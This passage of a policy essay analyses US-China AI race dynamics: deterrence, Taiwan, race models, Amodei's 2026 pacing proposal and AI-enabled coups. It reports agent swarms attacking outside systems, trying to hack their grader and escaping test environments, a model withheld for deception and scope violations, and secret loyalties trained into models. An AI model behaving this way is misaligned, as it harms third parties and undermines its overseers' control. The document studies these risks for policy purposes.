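MIRI also thinks that fully automated research might be too late a point to react, since it could move too fast for a rival to detect and stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. If that still leaves too little time, they say, inspections would let governments agree on earlier thresholds. MIRI finds this circular, because a government is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet it can't make a precise threat until it learns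 from inspections what the rival is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with espionage and vague threats and clarify both through talks. This is possible, but mistakes would be most likely in the early years.

RAND's Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a separate problem in 2025. A state that abandons its AI project loses the project, and a state that ignores the threat and suffers sabotage also loses it. It may therefore decide that it has little to lose by going ahead. If V is the value of finishing the project, C its cost, s the chance that sabotage stops it and P any extra punishment for trying, then the threat deters only if

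(1 − s) × V < C + P.

If finishing a project is worth 100 to a government and the project costs 5, sabotage alone must have more than a 95% chance of success to deter it. If the government also expects a punishment that costs it 45, the threshold falls to 50%. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to end up relying on the top rungs of the escalation ladder, where the threat is large but so is the risk of war. The calculation assumes that a government loses nothing by giving up. If it expects its rival to continue, stopping would leave it behind, so deterring it would take a stronger threat.

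Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even if it did not stop the project. The threat could push a rival towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection, and if the rival refused to talk, that could reveal its intentions. They are probably right that repeated sabotage would slow a rival. But a government that only slows its rival has to keep attacking, and each attack risks escalation.

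Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warned that bad intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression, and that the danger of mistakes comes from the race itself. The second reply is only partly convincing. Even without MAIM, states would spy and might panic, but preparing to carry out MAIM's threats requires breaking into a rival's networks in advance, and the rival might mistake the break-in for the start of an attack.

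The critics prefer different remedies. MIRI would set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a frontier model, because outsiders can see factories and large data centres more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. Countries would then give up some of AI's benefits for longer. Wildeford and Delaney mention a riskier alternative, in which the United States would protect its data centres, hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation for sabotage. This could keep an American victory possible, but it would also confirm Chinese fears.

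RAND's researchers put more weight on surviving a crisis. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. A state that can absorb a rival's breakthrough, or an attack on its own data centres, has less reason to panic.

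### How a leader could make attack less tempting

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could persuade its rivals that it would not use AI to threaten their survival, even if it were able to. A rival would have to accept three claims before an attack made sense: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, and that it would use it to crush the rival. The United States may only need to weaken the last claim. If a Chinese leader thought each claim had a 50% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were, the chance that all three were true would be 12.5%. If reassurance lowered the last figure to 20%, the combined chance would fall to 5%. If the first two claims were certain, the combined chance would be 20% even with the same reassurance.

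Promises are hard to believe when so much is at stake. Governments usually keep their word partly because they fear losing the trust of other countries, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer care. Its intentions could also change after an election or with the experience of power. Making a large sacrifice upfront proves little about a government's intentions, because an aggressive government would make it too and has even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it builds its AI.

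Patell and Guest begin with modest measures that could work together:

- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave.
- The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint.
- Congress could tighten its oversight of secret weapons programmes, covert action and first strikes.

These checks would make an attack politically harder but not impossible. The Trump administration said it did not need Congress's approval for its 2025 strikes on Iran, so a Chinese planner would be unwise to rely much on the need for congressional approval.

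The stronger measures are more speculative. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest accept that such measures are far outside normal policy, and that an aggressive United States might take the chips back by force. Checking that no secret AI project existed would require openness that could also help China copy American methods.

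Restraint therefore seems most useful while governments are still unsure what AI can do. If China became certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, few promises would reassure it.

### Taiwan's chip plants

A contest over AI could most easily become a military crisis over Taiwan, which China claims. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs for AI, and most of its leading plants are on the island. A Chinese blockade could therefore slow American AI without an attack on American soil. Chinese leaders might see a blockade as a middle step between cyberattacks and war with the United States, but American leaders might see it as the start of that war.

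American export controls have reduced what China would lose if TSMC stopped making the best AI chips. Chinese companies can't legally buy those chips, so a halt in production would hurt American developers much more. Building chip plants in the United States, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would reduce America's dependence on Taiwan. But it could also persuade China that its chance to use that dependence was running out, and it might make the United States less willing to defend the island.

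A blockade would be a poor way to erase the American lead, because existing data centres would keep running. If it made American companies miss one doubling of their compute while Chinese companies expanded as planned, IFP's estimate implies that the lead would shrink by only about three months. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would reduce economic output in the first year by about 9% in China and 3% in the United States. China would therefore need other reasons to impose one, or a strong belief that a few months would decide the contest.

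China has other reasons for a conflict over Taiwan, because its claim to the island is much older than the AI race. A war that began over sovereignty could also spread to AI facilities. Delaney notes that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting over Taiwan. Taiwan's chip plants add a motive to an existing dispute and give both sides more to attack if it turns violent.

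### What simulation games can show

Researchers have no completed race to superintelligence to study, so some use role-playing games. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies, choosing what to research, which policies to adopt and how to treat their rivals. Facilitators decide the results. The designers meant the game for present and future decision-makers, and people from government, industry and universities have taken part.

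In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and three co-authors drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races tended to destabilise relations between the teams. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises repeatedly changed the course of a game. Teams that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, an observation that Katzke and Futerman cite. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors suggest that a trailing state would feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its autonomy after the leader deployed transformative AI. This somewhat supports Patell and Guest's case for reassurance.

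A MIRI essay describes a different pattern in other tabletop exercises. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed both sides, but the author had not seen sabotage or even missile strikes halt AI development. He acknowledges that the sample was small. The pattern fits the objection that sabotage delays a project more reliably than it prevents one.

Governments can't use these results to estimate how likely a real attack is. The 43 games shared a design, and facilitators had to decide how powerful AI became and whether attacks worked. If they assumed that superintelligence would be decisive, players had good reason to fight over it. Players also knew that nobody would die and that the game would end within hours, so they risked less by making a dramatic move than a president would. More games under the same rules would give a more precise picture of how players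 behave under those rules, but would not fix these problems.

The games are better at revealing moves and misunderstandings that planners have missed. For example, if a losing team in just one of the 43 games attacks because it mistakes a commercial model for a weapon, a government can ask whether its own rival might make the same mistake and what would prevent it.

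## Working out how a lead affects safety

Even if China did nothing to stop it, a leading United States would still have to keep control of its own AI. Making AI safe takes time, and a leader has more time to spare than a follower. But a leader that badly wants to stay ahead may refuse to use any of that time for safety. A simple model of a race helps show what determines whether it does.

### The Racing to the Precipice model

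In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal publication 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

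Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much it dislikes the other's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams whose capabilities are public, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen a safety level s, the follower has two options.

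1. It can stay behind. The leader wins and succeeds with probability s, so the follower can expect s × (1 − e).
2. It can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. It then wins and can expect almost s − Δ.

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ / e, capped at 1.

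With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The follower could still win by cutting its safety level to 0.2, but the resulting 20% chance of an outcome worth 1 is worth the same to it as the 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5 that it has by staying behind.

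The model gives both teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enters this calculation. The more the follower fears the leader's victory, the less caution the leader can exercise and still win. A policy that widens the lead by holding the follower back may therefore fail to make the leader more cautious if it also raises the follower's enmity. For example, if export controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

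In the model, a lead is expressed as a fraction of the delay that complete safety would cause. If complete safety delayed a developer by 20 months, a four-month lead would count as 0.2 and an eight-month lead as 0.4. Nobody knows how long the delay would actually be, but it matters as much as the size of the lead. If it were only four months, a four-month lead would cover all of it, even at the highest enmity.

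### What teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams are usually safer when they know less about each other. The table applies their formulas to a race in which capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1. It shows the chance of disaster before anyone knows how large the lead will be.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
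| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the top left cell, neither team cuts safety, because doing so would add too little to its chance of winning. When a team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks only if that capability is low, and winners rarely have low capability. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close. Public rankings that show two developers close together could therefore make both less careful. However, public information can be safer than private information if enmity is low and skill matters little. According to the paper, secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust each other.

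More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is then more likely to have a close competitor. How cautious a company can be depends on its lead over its nearest competitor, even if that competitor is in the same country. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's nearest competitors, so the United States could be eight months ahead of China while neither company felt able to spare a week for safety work. American companies could use the national lead for that work only if they slowed down together.

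### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's simplifications matter when applying it to the real race. Each team's capability is fixed, so the follower can't copy the leader and neither can sabotage the other. Precautions always slow a team down, although in practice a serious failure can delay it more than preventing the failure would have. Teams choose their safety levels once, whereas real developers see what their rivals do and respond. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

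The most doubtful assumption is that everyone knows how safety levels translate into risk. Real developers disagree widely about the danger, and one that expects little danger will take few precautions however far ahead it is. A lead therefore improves safety only if the leading developer thinks precautions are needed.

### Spending a lead or guarding it

In the model, the leader uses as much of its lead as it can for safety and finishes barely ahead. Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a healthy lead would let the United States do something similar during the most dangerous stage of AI development. He thought a two-year lead might leave some margin for this, but a two-month lead would leave none. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* likewise favors a lead large enough to prevent a close race. It argues that the democracies already have a substantial advantage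 in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

A real leader has reasons to keep some of its lead in reserve, because it doesn't know how large the lead is and may fear being too slow more than being careless. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K3 are consistent with a lag of anywhere from under three months to about seven. If complete safety takes 20 months and enmity is 1, a leader that trusted the upper figure would choose a safety level of 0.35, while one that cautiously planned for a three-month lead over China would choose 0.15, less than half as much. A leader that expects victory to bring lasting power has even more reason to plan for the worst case, so the people who value a lead most may be the least willing to use it for safety.

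### Amodei's pacing proposal

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

Two months later Dario Amodei proposed a plan to slow AI development. As Puel (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, he had still considered this fundamentally impossible in January because autocracies would carry on. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other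 targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded it. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it is. He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers need to study. He believes an extra year or two now, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

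1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside specialists, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for its competitors. Evaluators there get desks, badges and company computers and can publish their findings without Anthropic's editing, according to HK01's *AI進化太快恐失控！Anthropic倡減速 OpenAI為安全同意踩煞車*. The company can demand redactions for a few reasons, such as trade secrets, but the evaluators may say so if a redaction affects their conclusions.
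2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. One idea is a series of checkpoints. A company whose model could break out of most test environments would have to show that the model had almost no tendency to do so. Some of this would need government help, including an exemption from antitrust law. Because laws take time, Amodei wants companies to begin voluntarily, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.
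3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with the most dangerous uses of AI and possibly ending in a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely soon.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts that, without such agreements, the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead before China overtakes them. An agreement would not remove the problem, because China might break it. By the time it did, he warns, AI could be powerful enough to give China geopolitical dominance, according to UDN's *狠踩大陸AI發展？科技巨頭拋「AI減速論」 環球時報指是冷戰劇本*. He therefore wants to widen the lead by denying China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, cracking down on distillation and protecting model weights from theft.

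HK01 describes Amodei as hoping that the United States can extend its lead over the next three to five years, which would give it more room to slow down. But he thinks a dangerous swarm could be possible within a year, which means much of that room might come after the danger it was meant to reduce.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes five principles: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. Anthropic has begun to follow some of them voluntarily. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He accepts that being at the front gives a company more influence over others' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field.

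In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills on chips and chip security and opposes letting federal law replace stricter state rules.

### Trump's refusal and other reactions

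Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump refused, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead because "whoever wins AI wins", and he dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax".

On 29 September 2026, after more reports of AI agents hacking into other companies' systems, Trump announced a voluntary accord on what he now calls "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control: monitoring of each model, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside evaluator and a committee of the company's board. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. It promotes the kind of outside checks that Amodei wanted,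 but it has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets its terms as letting companies press ahead and police themselves.

Chinese reactions were hostile too. UDN reports that the state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a Cold War script for containing China. A foreign ministry spokesman said that spreading threat narratives and competing maliciously would only disrupt the global governance of AI. If these reactions reflect what Chinese leaders think, widening the lead may also increase enmity, which would cancel some or all of the benefit in the model.

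People who want to race objected that the plan would help Beijing. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this argument in defence of Trump. David Sacks said that the two leading companies needed nobody's permission to slow down and that the prospect of lawsuits already gave them a reason to build safe systems. In The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the policy writer Aditya Sinha replies that the swarm attacked outsiders rather than OpenAI's customers, so customers could not have prevented the harm by switching to another company. Courts can make a company pay afterwards, but that is little use if the damage is irreversible.

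Other critics considered the plan too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry can police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank. This is a good objection to voluntary evaluators, though Amodei's later proposal would require them by law. Mowshowitz, who supports much of that proposal, thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence. He also thinks a company that races to the front to set a good example makes the others race.

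Sinha's own criticism is of trying to slow down and pull ahead at once. He cites a newer model of a two-player race, from the university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that accounts for the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. Amodei expects this from China, and his main remedy is to restrict its chips. But in the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, and restricting its chips does not increase that fear. Sinha notes that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip controls serve a different purpose from sharing data, since they could still keep a sprinting follower from catching up.

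### What safety would cost the United States

Ordinary safety rules appear to reduce the lead very little. The blogger Scott Alexander made the best-known estimate in late 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at bills that would make companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties. He used the budgets of two non-profit testers to estimate that testing would cost a company about $25 million, roughly a thousandth of the $25 billion or more needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer 1%. He guessed that the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, would add another 1%.

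A 2% rise in costs would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to 9.8-fold. If each doubling of the advantage adds a little over three months to the lead, as IFP estimates, the rules would shorten the lead by about three days. Even if Alexander's figure were ten times too low, the loss would be less than a month. By comparison, large chip exports to China could cut the advantage to about twofold, according to an IFP projection that Alexander cites. That would shorten the lead by more than seven months at the same rate.

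Alexander supports AI safety work and his figures are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for such rules to decide the race. He also points out that some rules could lengthen the lead. Security standards meant to stop AI from escaping a data centre also help to keep spies out, and tracking where chips go would make smuggling them harder. He worries more about rules for the businesses that use AI, such as Colorado's requirement for yearly checks for discrimination, because they could slow adoption.

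The estimate doesn't cover pacing. The rules he priced mostly require companies to test and disclose, whereas Amodei wants to gain a year or two by holding back progress. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States could do that too and keep its lead. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China overall, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. With equally good AI, the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. If it halved its research compute, it would still be about 1.3 times as fast by the same relationship, but it would give up about three and a half months of progress over a year.

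These figures leave out copying, which could help or hurt a leader that slows down. ChinaTalk estimates that copying roughly halves China's lag. Chinese developers have less left to copy as they get closer, so their progress should slow if American progress does. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American compute would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

If a company held back finished models to test them for longer, the lead might not shrink, because Chinese companies would have to wait for new models to distil. The delay would protect the public from a dangerous product, but it wouldn't slow the company's own progress, and it would do little about a model that escapes while researchers are still testing it or using it to build the next one.

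Parrack considers weak points in his own argument. China could pool its compute while American companies remained divided, or export controls could fail. In either case, the company that halved its research compute might no longer be the faster one.

### How the leaders behaved in 2026

The clearest example of a leader choosing caution is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The delay was short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision shows that competition does not always override safety, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold back a deceptive model, especially after the summer's incidents.

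Those incidents are weaker evidence about racing than they may seem. OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments and entered outside systems, including government ones, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour, according to Parrack. Anthropic disclosed similar but less severe cases. Companies in a hurry might well make such mistakes, but so might a company with no competitors, since nobody had much experience with agents this capable. The employees' statement is more direct evidence of pressure, because the signatories work at the companies, though it doesn't link the pressure to any particular failure.

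The incidents cast doubt on the assumption that precautions only slow a developer down. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. The incidents also show that a national lead of several months was not enough to make the leading companies careful.

Politicians and companies have often cited competition with China as a reason not to regulate AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes more secure by removing safeguards that might slow its AI development. He objects that AI capabilities spread too quickly for the resulting lead to last, while the dangers of weaker oversight remain. If both countries act on this belief, they both become less safe without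 gaining a lasting advantage.

If the argument were about the size of the lead, people who make it should become more open to safety rules as the lead grows, and should resist anything that shrinks it. Trump's position fails the first test. He estimated the lead at one to two years, so the United States could have taken several months for caution and stayed ahead. Sacks appears to fail the second. Alexander notes that he opposed safety regulation as a threat to the American position in the race while working to loosen controls on chip exports. Sacks could reply that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology, though Alexander doubts it.

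A government that intended to use its lead to work on safety could say in advance how many months of that lead it needed to keep and what it would do with the rest. The people Qian interviewed in Washington had no such figure, and without one, any lead can seem too small to use this way.

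## Testing whether primacy makes the leader overreach

A leader that can never say how large a lead it needs may also misjudge what the lead allows it to do. Critics of primacy call this hubris and often cite fallen empires as evidence. The charge is easier to test as three claims: that a leader overrates its lead, takes larger risks abroad, and loses restraints at home. Testing each claim requires comparing the leader with a weaker state or with itself before it led. Examples of leaders' mistakes are not enough, because weaker states make mistakes too.

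### Power and overconfidence in the laboratory

In a 2006 experiment, Dominic Johnson and his co-authors had about 200 volunteers play the leaders of imaginary countries in a dispute over diamonds. Before the game, the players predicted how they would rank against everyone else, and on average they ranked themselves too high. The most confident players were more likely to attack without provocation, and they tended to finish worse. The experiment did not test whether power makes people overconfident.

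*Power and overconfident decision making* (Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues, 2012) tested whether power makes people overconfident in five experiments. In three, some participants recalled an occasion when they had power. Another measured people's power at work, and the last assigned them to high- and low-power roles. People who felt powerful made overconfident decisions and lost money, but the effect disappeared when their power was not on their minds. An earlier experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Power and the Illusion of Control*, offered people a reward for predicting a roll of the dice. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll the dice themselves, compared with fewer than 70% of the others. That choice did them no harm, but ignoring advice can. In four studies, *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See,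 Morrison and colleagues, 2011) found that people with more power took less advice because they were surer of their own judgement.

Many such experiments ask people to remember or imagine having power, so participants may guess what the researchers expect and behave accordingly. *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* (Khademi, 2020) examined this problem with 1,632 people online. Power made them describe themselves as slightly more willing to take risks but had no significant effect on choices that affected their pay. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, the usual techniques for making people feel powerful failed in two of three studies.

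The finding about overconfidence has held up somewhat better. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, by Körner, Schütz and Petersen, reports three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. To vary power, one study had some participants imagine choosing a flatmate from several applicants and others imagine urgently needing a room. Power increased general overconfidence but had much less effect on people's mistaken belief that they could explain how everyday devices work.

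### How far these results carry to governments

Imagining a choice of flatmates is very different from governing a great power. A president has real power for years, which could make the effect stronger, but also has advisers and intelligence agencies whose job is to find mistakes. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) offers better evidence because it surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, most of them attending advanced military colleges. The officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. When they said 90%, the statements were true only 57% of the time.

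An error of that size matters most when a plan depends on several steps. If the five conditions for a secure lead are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 59% when each is 90% likely, but only 6% when each is 57% likely. This is only an illustration, because the officials were answering survey questions quickly, while governments can study a decision for months.

Careful study sometimes curbs overconfidence. Friedman cites one analysis that found 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts to be underconfident, and another that found American intelligence estimates on nuclear proliferation were overconfident at first but improved. But leaders can ignore such work. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, senior members of the Bush administration made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks and assumed that American forces could easily stabilise the country.

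The surveys do not show that power caused the officials' overconfidence. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys were about as overconfident as the officials, and the bias appeared among both American and non-American officials. No Chinese officials took part. The officials were also especially prone to believing false statements, which could lead them to exaggerate a rival's strength as easily as their own.

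Americans have both overestimated and underestimated their country's position relative to its rivals. The CIA overestimated how long the atomic monopoly would last. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that the United States had more. Estimates of the AI lead are also mixed. President Trump's is well above most careful ones, while some American analysts say that China has already caught up. Overconfidence among officials is therefore well established, but the evidence that primacy makes them overrate their lead is weak.

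### The dispute over American power after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States as the only great power, a situation political scientists call unipolarity. Three of them reached different conclusions about what would follow.

Christopher Layne argued in "The Unipolar Illusion" (1993) that other states would fear the United States' concentrated power and build up their own until they balanced it. He expected new great powers to emerge by about 2010. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, Layne (2006) admitted that he had been wrong about the timing, because other major states had reasons to side with the United States as well as to oppose it, the likely challengers had serious problems at home, and a state that already dominates is harder to balance than one still rising. But he thought China's rise might be fulfilling his prediction. China was concentrating first on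 closing the economic and technological gap, which would let it put off an arms build-up that might provoke the United States.

Layne also described how a leading state can come to overreach. To keep its position, it has to keep weakening possible rivals, so even a state that only wants to preserve its lead keeps expanding. He quotes the Athenian leader Alcibiades, who used this reasoning to urge Athens to invade Sicily, an invasion that ended in disaster.

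Wohlforth (1999) argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. Once a leader's advantage is large enough, opposing it becomes impractical, so no other state can fight for first place. Weaker major powers also have less reason to compete with each other because the leader can settle their disputes. The main danger he saw was that the United States would withdraw from the world, which is nearly the reverse of the hubris argument.

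Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), agreed that a unipolar world has no wars between great powers, but he expected the leader to fight weaker states often. During the Cold War, a small country threatened by one superpower could seek protection from the other, and the risk of a wider war made both superpowers more careful. With only one great power, such a country has no comparable protector and can't be sure how far the leader will go. It may therefore try to acquire nuclear weapons or test the leader's resolve, and the leader may attack to stop it. This can lead to war even if the leader only wants to keep things as they are, and a leader that wants to remake other countries gives them more reason to resist.

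### Counting the wars

Monteiro supports his argument by comparing how often great powers were at war in three periods. They spent 18% of their years at war from 1816 to 1945, when there were several of them, and 16% during the Cold War. From 1990 to 2011, the United States was at war in 13 of 22 years, or 59%, fighting in Kuwait in 1991, Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003.

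Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, replied that this was a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". By other measures, such as war deaths or the chance that any given state was fighting, he considered the period the most peaceful since the modern state system began in the seventeenth century. He also noted that the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan soon became campaigns against insurgents, which accounted for well over 90% of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990. A theory of how states threaten each other does not easily explain such campaigns.

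The result depends on the measure. Afghanistan and Iraq account for 11 of the 13 years of war. Counting only the years in which the United States went to war against a government lowers the total to four of 22, or 18%, the same as before 1945. The earlier averages also include great powers that fought less than the United States did. Korea and Vietnam kept the United States at war for about 13 of the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, or 30%, so the US share roughly doubled after the Cold War.

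Counting how often the United States entered a new war avoids both problems. The United States entered two major wars during the 44 years of the Cold War and four in the next 22 years, four times the rate. The count leaves out small invasions, such as Grenada and Panama in the 1980s, and four wars are too few to establish a pattern. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 also led directly to one of the four and helped make another politically possible.

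| Record since 1991 | Layne | Wohlforth | Monteiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state balanced American military power in the first 15 years | Contradicts his forecast | Supports his argument | Compatible with his argument |
| The United States fought several weaker states | Fits his account of an expanding leader | Allowed by his argument, but not explained by it | Supports his argument |
| China became a major rival | Supports his forecast, though later than he expected | Hard to reconcile with a lead lasting many decades | Outside the scope of his theory |
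| Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 | Fits only loosely | Fits an exception he made for weaker states without close American ties | Possible if the United States was not fully committed there |

The record supports the claim about risks abroad better than the claim about overrating a lead. Primacy seems to make wars against weaker states more likely, but it can't be the only cause. The United States attacked Iran in 2025 and was at war with it in 2026, after China had become a major rival. The record contains no case of a leader attacking a nuclear-armed great power. An overconfident American government with a lead in AI would therefore be more likely to start a war with a country like Iran than with China.

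Wohlforth thinks unipolarity allows such wars but does not require them, so a leader can learn from its failures. After Korea and Vietnam, the United States relied more on covert operations and on arming others. AI could weaken this learning. If drones replaced soldiers, a failed war would kill fewer of the leader's own people, and voters might have less reason to demand that it end.

Overconfidence might even benefit a state. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) simulated competing states on a computer and found that overconfident states came to outnumber those that judged their chances accurately. The overconfident states started more fights that they lost, but they also won some that cautious states would have avoided. This may help explain why overconfidence is so common among governments, but it is little reassurance to a state facing a nuclear-armed rival,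 because a single mistake could lose more than many victories had gained.

### Holding power without soldiers and officials

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted down martial law within hours.

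In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examine how AI could remove this safeguard. If AI systems did most of the work of an army and a civil service, whoever controlled them would no longer need the consent of thousands of people. A head of state could order them to ignore a court or an election result. A developer could also give its models a secret loyalty by training them to behave normally until they had a chance to help one person take power. This loyalty could spread if governments used the models to build military systems or developers used them to train later models.

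Another danger they describe is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government might be able to plan a takeover, break into military networks or design weapons using millions of copies of a model that nobody else had. They could do this before legislators or the public knew the model existed.

Forethought proposes safeguards against each of these:

- Developers should train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, even when the order comes from the head of the company or the government.
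- Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, and strong security should stop insiders from adding them.
- Several organisations should have access to the most capable systems, and developers should disclose what their models can do and how much compute they use internally.
- Armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single system or person controls most of their strength.

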